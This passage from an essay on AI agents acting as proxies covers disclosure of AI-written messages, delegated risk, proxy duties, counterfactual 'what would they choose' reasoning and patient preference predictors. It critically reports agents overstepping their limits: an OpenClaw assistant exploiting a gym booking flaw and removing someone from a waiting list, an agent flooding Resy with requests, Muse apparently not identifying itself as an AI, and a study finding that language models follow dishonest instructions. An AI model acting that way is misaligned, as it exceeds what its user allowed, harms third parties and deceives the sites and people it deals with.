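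*ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (Wang and Luppi, 2026) is a study of 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in romantic communication. In one, a woman had discovered that her husband used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and for months of apologies. In the most popular reply, the main objection was to the lying. Such discoveries often made people doubt the whole history of a relationship. Wang and Luppi searched partly for stories of difficulty and discovery, so these cases are probably more common in their collection than in life. Some people reacted differently, including a wife who was annoyed at first but decided that her husband's use of ChatGPT showed he cared.

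Telling the recipient that an AI wrote the message is more honest, but it does not restore what the message would have meant. Wang and Luppi cite an experiment in which a brief disclosure made up for only part of the loss. Senders may also be reluctant to disclose in the cases where readers most want them to. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found that when a writer had done little to deliberately steer the AI, readers thought disclosure more necessary and writers thought it less so. Mara did nothing to steer her agent's message to Ben. If he finds out that the agent wrote it, he may wonder about the other nine, and she will have trouble convincing him that she wrote them.

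## How risk, responsibility and scale change when a proxy chooses

An apology loses much of its value if the recipient learns that an agent sent it. Other choices change even if nobody finds out that an agent made them, because the agent is risking someone else's money or because it can do in an hour what its user would do in a year.

### One bet or a hundred

Tom, the user who is content with his takeaways, turns down a bet on a coin toss that would win him £200 or lose him £100, and the refusal goes into his log. Later, his agent finds someone offering 100 of these bets, each on a separate toss.

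One bet gains Tom £50 on average, so 100 bets gain £5,000. If he wins w of them, his total is

200w − 100(100 − w) = 300w − 10,000,

which is a loss only if he wins 33 or fewer. The probability of that is about 0.04%, so an agent that copied his refusal 100 times would cost him an almost certain gain.

Many people would refuse one such bet but accept a hundred of them. The economist Paul Samuelson argued that this is inconsistent. Suppose Tom would refuse a single bet however much he had already won or lost. After 99 bets he would refuse the hundredth, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, agrees that the pattern is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory, which tells people to weight each outcome's value by its probability and choose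 the option with the highest total. But she notes that the pattern is very common.

Whether the agent should take the 100 bets depends on why Tom refused the first one:

| Why Tom refused one bet | What the agent should do about 100 |
|---|---|
| He had very little money | Refuse, unless he now has enough to cover a run of losses |
| Losing £100 would hurt more than winning £200 would please him | Accept, if he will look only at the final total |
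| He thinks gambling is wrong | Refuse |
| He did not trust the person tossing the coin | Find out who is tossing it now |

The first explanation applies to few people if the value of money rises with the logarithm of a person's wealth, as economists often assume. Every doubling of wealth is then worth the same, and Tom should refuse the single bet only if he has less than £200 in total.

On the second explanation, suppose each pound lost counts for 2.5 times as much as a pound won. One bet is then worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25, so he refuses it. If he looks only at the total from 100 bets, he should want them, because that total is almost never a loss. But if the agent notifies him after every toss and he feels each loss separately, the 100 bets are worth −2,500 to him.

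Even if Tom would want the bets, the agent needs enough money to keep going. If it starts with £300, it has nearly a one in four chance of running out and having to stop early. The bets also have to be independent. If all 100 depended on the same toss, Tom would have a 50% chance of losing £10,000. An agent that buys 100 different shares may be closer to this situation than it seems, because share prices often fall together.

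### One user or all of them

A company whose agents serve millions of people faces many bets, even if each user faces only one. Thoma's moral proxy problem is whether an artificial agent stands in for a low-level agent, such as its user, or a high-level agent, such as the designer or regulator who can control many artificial agents at once. How cautious the artificial agent should be depends on the answer.

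In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its only team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second option saves more people on average, 1.5 against 1, but Thoma thinks many people would choose the first after careful thought, and that doing so is neither irrational nor immoral. She finds the case even clearer if the chance of saving three is only 34%, which still gives the second option a slightly higher average.

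Suppose a designer must set one rule for 100 independent cases like the original one. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always taking the chance saves 150 on average, and saves fewer than the certain rescue only if it succeeds 33 times or fewer, which has a 0.04% probability, the same as a loss on Tom's hundred bets. Caution that seemed reasonable in one case seems excessive across all 100. Thoma gives a similar example with self-driving cars, where making the cautious choice in each of 100,000 dangerous situations leads to 300 expected deaths instead of 200.

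Designers usually try to build agents that maximise the expected value of some measure of success, without giving extra weight to avoiding bad outcomes. Thoma argues that this implicitly adopts the high-level view. That view is defensible for rescue centres, because the designer decides many cases at once and the cautious rule would almost certainly save fewer lives.

For a surrogate agent, it also matters who receives the winnings:

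| Arrangement | Expected total | Chance that Tom loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's agent takes one bet for him | £50 | 50% |
| Tom's agent takes 100 bets for him | £5,000 | 0.04% |
| The company's agents take one bet for each of 100 users, including Tom | £5,000 | 50% |

The company can expect the same total from the last two arrangements, but in the last one about 50 of its users lose £100 each. Other people's winnings do not compensate Tom unless the users share them. As Thoma points out, such a high-level decision does not change the odds in any individual case, so a cautious user has no reason to agree to it. By contrast, a rule that all self-driving cars should drive in a way that prevents traffic jams can benefit everyone who accepts it.

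Letting users set how cautious their agents are would respect their disagreements about risk. Thoma sees this as a good argument for the low-level view, though she also stresses that the view leads to worse overall results. Those results are easier to accept when each user bears only their own losses than when the agents' choices put other people's lives at risk.

An agent acting for one person can consider that person's risks together, but it should not accept a risk to them on the grounds that losses and gains will average out across the company's users.

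### Taking a risk for somebody else

Tom is entitled to gamble his own savings. Suppose he has twice put £2,000 into a friend's new café, knowing he would probably lose the money. His AI agent then finds a third café with the same odds. His past choices suggest that he tolerates risk, but he might have invested out of friendship, or because he could afford to lose £4,000 but no more.

Thoma suggests that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk is unknown, one attractive principle is to adopt the most cautious attitude that would still be reasonable. If the agent misjudges Tom's attitude, it could lose his money on a risk he may never have wanted to take, whereas he at least accepts the possibility of loss when he chooses a risk himself.

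The principle works best for rare, large risks, where a mistaken refusal means only a missed opportunity. When an agent makes the same small decision hundreds of times, such as whether to pay extra for a refundable ticket, too much caution becomes expensive. The agent would do better to ask Tom once how much he is willing to lose in a year.

### What people will have a machine do

A person's record of honest choices may not predict what they will ask of an agent. Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025) by having people give machines tasks that rewarded cheating. Participants asked for more cheating when they could set a general goal, or choose the examples the machine learned from, than when they had to tell it exactly what to do. Language models were also far more likely than human agents to carry out fully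 dishonest instructions.

Suppose an employee has filed 40 accurate expense claims. She then connects an agent to her bank account and tells it to get as much money back from her employer as it can. The 40 claims fit the rule "she never claims money she isn't owed", but they also fit "she never types a false figure herself". If she follows only the second rule, she might be happy for the agent to inflate a taxi fare as long as she doesn't have to see it.

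Behavioural matching gives no clear answer here, because the agent could match what she would do if she filled in the form herself or what she would let an agent do if she left the details to it. Her log contains only the first kind of choice.

An agent can also cheat without its user wanting it to. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* describes an Australian man, Andrew, who asked his assistant to book him into a morning class. The assistant reportedly used a flaw in the booking software to reserve classes months ahead, which the gym doesn't allow. It also removed the person at the top of a waiting list, moving Andrew from fourth to third. When he told it to undo this, it replied that it could not add the person back.

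Andrew's past bookings would have been little help. He had presumably never removed anyone from a waiting list, but gym members normally have no way to do that, so his log was no evidence of whether he would have refused. People's records often look scrupulous partly because they couldn't have done anything worse.

It is also unclear who should answer for what the agent did. Andrew did not request the action or design the software, but he chose to use the agent and benefited from what it did. An executive at JPMorgan Chase has warned that customers who hand over their login details could be responsible for an agent's unwanted transactions, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*.

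Many writers on AI ethics would divide responsibility between users and designers. Thoma argues that this is hard when the two would have chosen differently. If a company makes its agents indifferent to risk because the average result is better, it seems unfair to blame a cautious user for a loss the user would have avoided. But if the company makes its agents as cautious as their users, it seems unfair to blame the company for the worse overall result.

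### Two hundred checks an hour

People who want a table at a busy restaurant often check for cancellations several times a day, and nobody objects. In 2026, a venture capitalist asked the agent Instinct to find him a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib in New York. The booking service Resy banned him after the agent checked "hundreds of times every hour of the day", according to a CNN report quoted in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* (Jackson, 2026).

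ynet's *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם* puts the rate at about 200 requests an hour, rising to one every 0.4 seconds when new tables became available. The man discovered the ban when he tried to book a meal with his parents, and Resy later restored his account. At 200 requests an hour, the agent would make 4,800 a day. Someone who checked ten times a day would need 16 months to make that many.

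The agent might have been following the same rule a person would. "Check whenever you have a spare moment" produces a few checks a day for someone with a job, but an agent is always free, so it would check constantly. People get tired or bored, so they rarely need a rule about how often to check. Their logs record how often they checked, but not how often they would think it fair to check if checking took no effort.

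A single request costs Resy almost nothing, but thousands of users with agents like this one could put a heavy load on its systems. Speed also affects other diners. Suppose a cancelled table appears at a random moment, when one diner is refreshing the page every minute and another diner's agent is checking every 0.4 seconds. The first diner waits 30 seconds on average before the next check, and the agent waits 0.2 seconds. The chance that the person finds the table first is

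0.2 / 60 = 1/300.

If 50 diners all used equally fast agents, each would have a one in 50 chance, just as they would if they all checked by hand. None would be better off, but if each agent checked every 0.4 seconds, Resy would have to handle 450,000 requests an hour. Each diner would still have a reason to use an agent as long as the others did. Even a purely self-interested user might therefore welcome a common limit, unlike the cautious user who gains nothing from the company's bets.

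The Insider's *Британские рестораны возвращаются к бронированию по телефону из-за ИИ-агентов*, citing The Guardian, reports that more British restaurants are taking bookings by phone to keep AI agents out. Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, answers the phone himself from 11 every morning and recently told an AI caller never to ring again. Agents may therefore make booking harder for everyone, including the people who use them to save effort.

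Resy lets people find and book tables through Claude, but Inc. Russia reports that the company restricts other agents to protect its security and avoid overloading its systems. According to Resy's *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud*, bookings by bots and brokers lead to four times as many no-shows as bookings by its users in general. That figure includes resellers, so it is weak evidence about agents whose users want to eat the meal, though the concern about load applies to those agents too.

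### Duties that come with the role

Companies that make agents often say that the agent only carries out its user's wishes. When websites blocked Muse, Meta argued that refusing a personal agent means refusing the customer behind it, according to VirasoroVirtual's *Los sitios web empiezan a cerrarle la puerta a los agentes* (2026). Perplexity, which Amazon sued over its shopping agent, compares the agent to an extension of the user and accuses Amazon of not believing in people's right to have an assistant or employee act for them.

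Perplexity's own comparison with an employee suggests that, contrary to this view, an agent may not do everything its user may do, and matching the user's choices is not enough. People who act for others have duties that their clients cannot waive. A lawyer may not give a court evidence the lawyer knows is false, even if the client would lie without hesitation. A broker may not help a client manipulate a share price, however many times the client has done it alone.

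Professional duties can require a proxy to do more than the client would. A lawyer who copied a client's habit of missing deadlines, for example, would be negligent.

These duties protect third parties as well as clients, and some of the reasons for them also apply to software. A client usually can't check everything a lawyer does, and the other side in a case has to be able to rely on the lawyer's statements. Similarly, a user can't supervise an agent that makes a request every 0.4 seconds, and the people behind the user on a waiting list have no say in the agent's instructions.

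The law on AI agents is still unsettled. In March 2026, a federal court in California found that an agent may break the law by entering Amazon accounts against Amazon's rules, even with the user's permission, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. An appeals court vacated the resulting order against Perplexity in August, and the dispute continues.

A website's rules are not automatically moral duties. Perplexity says that Amazon wants to keep agents out because they don't look at its advertisements, and Amazon's own agent buys from other companies' sites. But a user cannot give an agent the website's permission. At the least, an agent should not pretend to be a person to get past a block. Amazon told the Los Angeles Times that Muse appeared not to identify itself as an AI agent when it used Amazon's site (*Meta's viral AI agent can now book travel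 and shop for you*, 2026).

Some tasks require knowledge that only the user has. United Airlines says only a human can confirm at check-in that a bag contains no explosives, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. An agent might correctly predict that a passenger would tick the box, as she has on every flight, but it doesn't know what she packed.

Such limits matter even when, as a defender of matching could object, the user can do what the agent refuses to do. A client whose lawyer refuses to lie can still lie in person, but the client then has to decide to lie and take responsibility for it. The limits also have a practical effect when the act depends on speed, because nobody can refresh a page every 0.4 seconds by hand.

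A broker's duties also differ depending on whether the broker is following an instruction or guessing what the client wants. In the United States, a broker who recommends an investment to an ordinary customer must reasonably believe that it is in the customer's best interest, but this duty does not cover an order that the customer places unprompted. Tom places such an order if he tells his agent to invest in the third café, but if the agent invests because Tom backed the first two, it is acting on its own judgement and should have to justify the risk.

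## What the question "what would they have chosen?" leaves unspecified

Tom's agent can ask him before it backs a third café, but sometimes an agent can't ask. Mara has been looking for a flat for months. While she is on a seven-hour flight without internet, a landlord emails to offer her one and gives her an hour to accept. Her agent has permission to reply for her, but her log contains nothing about renting. Under behavioural matching, the agent should choose as she would if she could answer the email herself.

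Someone who doubts that the agent can do this might have any of three problems in mind:

| Problem | Everyday example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | What a stranger on the bus had for breakfast | More evidence |
| The question is incomplete | Whether Leeds is far away | Saying where from |
| There is no fact of the matter | How a coin that nobody tossed would have landed | Deciding on some other basis |

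These are easy to confuse because the agent has no answer in either case. But a better model of Mara would help only if the problem is that the agent doesn't know enough about her.

### Nearest possible worlds

"If Mara had seen the email, she would have accepted" is a counterfactual conditional, a claim about what would have happened if things had been different. The most popular accounts of such claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) sets out, use possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been. On these accounts, the claim about Mara is true if she accepts in every world where she sees the email and as little else as possible differs from the actual world.

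A world where the plane has internet access might be similar enough to count, but one where Mara is also a millionaire would be too different. The philosopher David Lewis, who developed one version of the account, relied here on people's ordinary sense of overall similarity, which is vague and depends on context.

Two worlds can also be equally similar to the actual one. *What If Bizet and Verdi Had Been Compatriots?* (Shaffer, 2016) discusses an example from W. V. O. Quine. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If they had come from the same country, would Bizet have been Italian or Verdi French? The two changes seem equally small.

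Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, who developed a similar account at about the same time, disagree about such ties. Suppose Mara accepts the flat in one of the nearest worlds and declines it in another that is equally near:

| | "She would accept" | "She would decline" | "She would accept or she would decline" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | True |
| Lewis | False | False | False |

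Stalnaker assumes a single nearest world, so either "she would accept" or "she would decline" has to be true, but in a tie nothing settles which. Lewis requires all the nearest worlds to agree, so in a tie neither is true. On his account, what an agent does in a tie depends on how its rule is worded. It declines under "accept only if she would accept" and accepts under "decline only if she would decline."

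Everyday speech seems to favour Stalnaker, because someone who doubts that a coin would have landed heads appears to be saying that it would have landed tails. But Todd, Rabern and Schwarz point out in *Illusions of Commutativity* that "I don't think Sam is at home" also sounds like "I think Sam is not at home", although a person can have no opinion about where Sam is.

They also imagine 100 identical coins that nobody ever tosses and that would land by pure chance. Taken at face value, Stalnaker's principle implies that there is a correct list of how all 100 would have landed, even though nothing about the coins explains why one would have been heads and another tails. His supporters can deny that any such list exists, but Todd and colleagues argue that this requires rejecting a seemingly harmless piece of ordinary logic. Williamson (1988), in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, also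 sides with Lewis. Denying that Mara would accept is different from asserting that she would decline, so each claim can still be either true or false.

Which account is right matters little here, because neither gives an agent an answer to copy in a tie. It matters more that chance can settle a tie, as a coin toss does. If Mara would have been so evenly torn about the flat that chance decided, even a perfect predictor might have no correct answer to find.

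### Brother Fox and John Storar

Courts faced these difficulties long before anyone built AI surrogates. Under the standard of substituted judgement, a surrogate makes the decision the patient would have made if able to. *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals* (Nagasawa, 2008) examines how this standard applies to two patients in New York.

Brother Joseph Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order, suffered severe brain damage during a hernia operation in 1979. A respirator kept him alive in a vegetative state, and his doctors saw no reasonable chance of recovery. He had said that he would not want such treatment in a hopeless condition. The trial judge asked what Fox would choose if he became competent for a moment, and concluded that he would have the respirator removed.

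The philosopher Edward Wierenga found a flaw in the judge's question. It imagines Fox competent to decide, and therefore conscious, but Fox had approved of removing a respirator only from someone deeply unconscious and beyond hope.

Fox's remarks were about Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a coma. The court in her case had imagined her miraculously lucid for a short time and aware that she would soon return to the same condition. Fox had said nothing about such a situation, and a man who had just regained lucidity by a miracle might well hope for another.

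Nagasawa's solution is to keep consciousness and unconsciousness in separate worlds. The question is then whether Fox, conscious in the nearest possible world, would agree to remove the respirator from the unconscious Fox in the actual world. Given what he had said, he presumably would. Instructions about what to do when someone is absent need the same care. If Mara has said "when nobody can reach me, let my sister decide", the agent should not dismiss this instruction on the grounds that a Mara who could answer would be reachable.

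In *Eichner v. Dillon*, New York's highest court held that Fox had made the decision himself before he lost the ability to do so, so it did not need to ask what he would have chosen (Wachtler, 1981).

John Storar, who was 52, had a profound intellectual disability and had never been able to make a reasoned decision about treatment. He was dying of bladder cancer. He disliked the blood transfusions he was receiving, and his mother wanted them stopped. The trial judge, Boehm, agreed with her that Storar would want this "were he able to make a decision and to articulate it". The higher court reversed the ruling. Judge Wachtler thought it unrealistic to ask what a competent Storar would want, and quoted an expert who had compared it to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?"

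Nagasawa gives several reasons why nobody can determine what Storar would have chosen. Nobody knows what the nearest possible world with a competent Storar is like, or which facts would have to be different. Even if somebody did, Storar never made a reasoned decision from which to infer what he would choose. Several worlds may also be equally near, with Storar agreeing to stop the transfusions in only some of them. Only the last reason suggests that there is no fact about what he would have chosen, since the others could just reflect ignorance. Nagasawa leaves open whether the problem is only practical or more fundamental.

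Assuming that Storar would have wanted what the average person wants does not help, because there is no evidence that a competent Storar would have had typical preferences. An agent that fills gaps in a user's record with what most people do makes a similar assumption, though it usually has more evidence about its user.

Wrigley (2011), in *The Problem of Counterfactuals in Substituted Judgement Decision‐Making*, objects more generally to using possible worlds to assess what surrogates do. Wrigley argues that often nobody can say definitely whether a claim about the patient is true, and that there is strong pressure to interpret many such claims charitably and accept them. That would seriously weaken a standard meant to keep surrogates in check. If Mara complained about her agent's reply to the landlord, the agent's maker could defend a yes by imagining her rested, or a no by imagining her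 tired.

### Which version of the person to imagine

Unlike Storar, Mara has made decisions all her adult life, so there may well be facts about what she would do in a given state of mind. In her case, the problem is more likely that the question is underspecified. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, argue that substituted judgement, as usually stated, is "indeterminate in content". A surrogate has to imagine the patient competent, but competence comes in degrees, and the standard does not specify how competent the imagined patient should be. It also does not specify the other decision conditions, which are the imagined patient's beliefs, mood, information and circumstances.

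Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, describes several ways to fill them in. Each has an equivalent for Mara:

| Imagine the patient | Imagine Mara |
|---|---|
| As they were when last competent | At the departure gate, after four hours' sleep |
| At the height of their powers | On her best day, thinking quickly and clearly |
| Deciding as they characteristically do | On an ordinary evening, in her usual frame of mind |
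| In idealised conditions | Fully informed about the flat, with time to think and nobody pressing her |

A patient who was frightened and in pain when last competent might have refused a treatment they would have accepted on a better day. Even a surrogate who knew the patient perfectly would have to decide which of these choices to follow.

### An hour to take the flat

Suppose Mara's agent does know her perfectly. The flat costs £150 a month more than she planned to spend and is on a busy road. She is travelling with her partner, Leo, who would live there too, so the agent can't ask him either. Her choice depends on whether she has slept and whether she has talked to him:

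| | Alone | After talking with Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | Accepts, because it is the best flat she has seen | Declines, because Leo reminds her about the noise |
| Tired | Declines, because she can't face moving | Accepts, because Leo offers to organise the move |

All four predictions in the table are certain, so the agent has all the evidence it needs about Mara, and none of her choices is left to chance. It still can't say what she would choose, because nobody has specified the conditions. Specifying that she is rested isn't enough, because a rested Mara accepts or declines depending on whether she talks to Leo.

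Here the agent has the right rule, but it gives different answers in different conditions. With the posting abroad, by contrast, several rules fitted her record and the agent could not tell which was hers.

To train or test an agent on cases like this, a developer needs a correct answer, called a label, to compare with the agent's. But the hour passes while Mara is in the air, so she never makes the choice. If the developer asks her after she lands, she will be answering after seven hours on a plane with Leo beside her, and she may already know what the agent did.

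The developer could instead ask Mara a month earlier what she would want if a flat came up while she was flying. Broström warns against confusing an actual preference about a hypothetical situation with a hypothetical preference. Mara's answer would express the preference she has when asked about a future flight. It would not show what she would prefer on the flight, with the email in front of her. Researchers who test how well relatives predict patients' choices usually have to rely on such answers.

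Suppose a developer asked 1,000 travellers at the arrivals gate what they would have chosen in decisions they had missed. The labels would look like any others, and a clone might learn to match 95% of them. That figure would measure only how well the clone predicts the answers people give on arrival, which may differ from the answers they would give at other times.

### A measure or a tool

Broström also distinguishes between a standard as a measure, which determines whether a decision is right, and a standard as a tool, which people use to reach a decision. A standard can be a good tool without being a good measure. For example, "Choose what you would want for yourself" seems wrong as a measure of how well a surrogate has decided, but it could be a fairly reliable way to work out what the patient would have wanted. A standard can also be a good measure even if people often get the wrong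 result when they apply it.

Asking "What would Mara choose?" can therefore help the agent despite the question's gaps. It might prompt the agent to check her budget, find her complaints about noise in her current flat and notice that she discusses large decisions with Leo. The developer can then use something else to judge whether this works, such as asking Mara three months later whether she is happy with the outcome. But if the developer judges the agent's choice by whether it matches what Mara would have chosen, the question needs a definite answer, and for the flat there isn't one until somebody specifies the conditions under which she would be deciding.

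### When the conditions make no difference

A defender of behavioural matching could reply that most decisions are not like this one. If the rent had been £9,000 a month, Mara would have declined whether she was rested or tired, and with or without Leo. People have many stable dispositions like this, which lead them to the same choice under all plausible conditions. An agent could predict her choice under a range of conditions and act on the prediction only if it stayed the same.

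This is a good reply, and it probably covers most of an agent's routine work. But the range has to include what Mara knows as well as how she feels. She books airline A whether she is tired or rested, and might switch only if she had read airline B's baggage terms. The test also requires a model that can predict how one person's mood and the people around her affect her choices, which would be difficult for clones like the digital twins of survey respondents.

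### A probability instead of an answer

When the prediction does change with the conditions, the agent could settle for a probability. Suppose that on the plane Mara has a 20% chance of being rested and a 90% chance of having talked with Leo, and that these are independent. She accepts if she is rested and alone, or if she is tired and has talked with him, so the probability that she accepts is

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 74%.

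On a typical Saturday at home, the chances might be 80% and 75%, which gives

0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 35%.

A probability is a sensible way to express uncertainty about Mara's state, but the agent still has to know whether to imagine her on the plane or at home.

Philosophers also disagree about what such a number would measure. If "she would accept" has a probability of 74% and "she would decline" has a probability of 26%, the two add up to 100%, which suggests that one of them must be true. Stalnaker held this view, and Lewis rejected it. *Credences for strict conditionals* addresses a related difficulty for accounts on which a conditional is true only if its outcome holds in every relevant possible world. A developer can avoid the dispute by treating 74% as the share of many similar flights that Mara would accept.

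The agent then needs a way to get from the probability to a decision. Suppose a mistaken yes would cost Mara £3,000 to get out of the lease, and a mistaken no would lose her a flat worth £500 to her. If p is the probability that she would accept, and her acceptance would mean that the flat was right for her, the agent should accept only if

500p > 3,000(1 − p),

which requires p to be above 86%. At 74% it should decline, even though she would probably have accepted. That seems reasonable, but the agent is then weighing the costs of a mistake, which is different from choosing as she would choose.

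### Letting the principal choose the conditions

The conditions under which we should imagine a person deciding are partly a moral question. Broström argues that the answer should depend on why it matters what a patient would have decided. If it matters because people usually know what is good for them, a surrogate should probably imagine the patient well informed and unhurried. If the aim is to let people live in their own way, it may be better to imagine the patient as they usually are, faults included.

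The usual justification for asking what a patient would have chosen is that patients have a right to make their own decisions. Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, doubt that this right supports following decisions that nobody made. People often enjoy choosing for themselves, and children get better at it with practice, but a permanently unconscious patient gets neither benefit when a surrogate guesses correctly. So the authority of a person's actual choices may not extend to hypothetical ones.

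Broström suggests that surrogates should instead see substituted judgement as a way of showing respect by taking the patient's perspective seriously. On this view, an honest surrogate who guesses wrong has done the patient no moral harm. In *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, Johansson and Broström (2011) add that using possible worlds to repair the standard may solve its logical problem but neglect this moral side. Their view is plausible for a family at a hospital bedside, but it would be less useful to Mara, who wants a suitable flat and could end up with a year's lease on the wrong one.

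Unlike a patient already in a coma, Mara can also choose the decision conditions herself. Before she boards, she can tell the agent, for example, to decide as she would after a night's sleep and a talk with Leo. The agent would then decline the flat. Even if she is tired when she gives the instruction, it is a decision she has actually made, so the agent can follow it without working out which imagined Mara has the most authority. If she might still be evenly torn under those conditions, she can add what the agent should do then, such as asking the landlord for another day.

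## What predicting patients' treatment choices has shown

Mara can give her agent instructions before she boards a plane, but many patients lose the ability to decide without leaving instructions. Someone else, usually a relative, then has to choose for them, and under the standard of substituted judgement that person should choose as the patient would. *Clarifying substituted judgement* (Phillips and Wendler, 2014) traces the standard to English property cases in the early nineteenth century. Before then, courts could spend an incapacitated person's money only for that person's own benefit, even if the person would clearly have wanted to help a relative in need. The new standard let judges consider such wishes, and American courts later applied it to medical treatment.

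Medicine has more experience than any other field of deciding as another person would, and researchers have measured how well people do it.

### How well relatives guess

In a typical study, researchers describe a medical situation to a competent person and ask what treatment they would want. For example, the person might imagine being in a coma after a stroke, breathing only with a machine and unlikely to wake up, and say whether the doctor should try to revive them if their heart stops. A relative separately guesses the person's answers, and accuracy is the share of guesses that match.

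*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment choices 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy.

Later figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) found a median agreement of 71% between surrogates and patients across studies, ranging from 33% to 100%. Both extremes came from one study of only 14 pairs, in which surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia were always right, while those who only heard a description were right a third of the time.

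People also overestimate how well they know each other's wishes. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but the share who gave exactly the right answer ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. On resuscitation, 27% were wrong.

Even these figures can overstate surrogates' skill when most patients want the same thing. Another study titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about emergency treatment for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, so always guessing yes would have been slightly more accurate.

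The study therefore also reports kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce. Both patients and surrogates said yes 97.5% of the time, so chance alone would make them agree in 0.975² + 0.025², or about 95.1%, of cases. This gives

kappa = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18.

Across the study's four scenarios, surrogates matched 76.5% of patients' answers, but kappa ranged only from −0.02 to 0.18.

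### What a correct guess matches

These studies compare a relative's guess with the patient's own forecast, made while well. Broström's warning applies here because that forecast may differ from what the patient would decide in the actual situation.

The difference could be large. Suppose that 80% of patients' yes-or-no forecasts are right about what they would decide, and that a relative matches 68% of the forecasts, which is the figure the study would report. If the relative disagrees with every mistaken forecast, the relative predicts 68 + 20 = 88% of the decisions correctly. If the relative repeats every mistaken forecast, the figure is 68 − 20 = 48%.

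Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, suggest that stress and grief could also make relatives less accurate at predicting a patient's choices in real decisions than in hypothetical ones.

### Predicting from what other people want

The same paper tested a rule that uses no information about the individual patient. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. It came from surveys of the American public, including one in which 75% of adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

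In scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Shalowitz and colleagues think both scored well because these scenarios were easier than most. Surrogates who knew the patient did no better on average than a rule that would give the same answer for anyone. But the surrogates and the rule may have been right about different patients. The rule is wrong about everyone who would want treatment in a permanent coma, and a relative might know that the patient is one of them.

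Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version in 2014, the Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would ask a large sample of people about hypothetical treatments and link their answers to characteristics such as age, sex and religion. A model could use these links to estimate what a similar patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) explains that Rid and Wendler considered giving the prediction different amounts of authority. It could simply inform the family's discussion, or it could stand unless a surrogate objected. In the strongest version, doctors would follow it unless there was a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values.

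Many people seem to like the idea of an AI that predicts which treatment they would choose. In one survey, 78.9% of 1,169 respondents said they would want such a predictor to play a part in treatment decisions if a car accident left them unable to decide (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025, *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*).

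### The Swiss prototype

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first working prototype with machine learning. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained three models:

| Model | Information used |
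|---|---|
| Simple | Demographic facts |
| Clinical | Data that a hospital's electronic records would probably contain |
| Personalised | Richer information about the person's preferences |

All three models, even the one with only demographic facts, predicted people's answers better than their partners did, and the highest average accuracy was 70.6%. In Meier and colleagues' smaller sample from the same Swiss survey, 63.3% wanted resuscitation, so predicting yes for everyone would have been right about 63% of the time. The best model probably improved on that by about seven percentage points, and only on one question.

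### A model of one patient

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) argue for predictions that draw on the patient's own life. They describe S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population model might predict that most women like S would refuse it, but S might be an exception.

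They propose further training a language model on material by or about the patient, which could include emails, social media posts, past treatment decisions and answers to medical questionnaires. Developers could give medical records more influence by training the model on them more times. The model would also predict how strongly the patient held a preference and how much she would want her family involved.

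NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. The prototype models how people weigh priorities such as comfort and a longer life. Its agreement rate is well above the Swiss result, but the two systems answered different questions, and the figure means little unless we know how well a simple rule would have done.

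### Whether the data express what a patient values

Critics doubt that a person's digital life contains much about their treatment values. People often post a polished version of themselves, or hide opinions that their family would dislike. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) accept this in their reply, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, but point out that developers could use interviews or health records instead. They add that people may also try to make a good impression when they plan their care with a doctor. This is a fair reply to anyone who objects only to social media, but it means the other sources need checking too.

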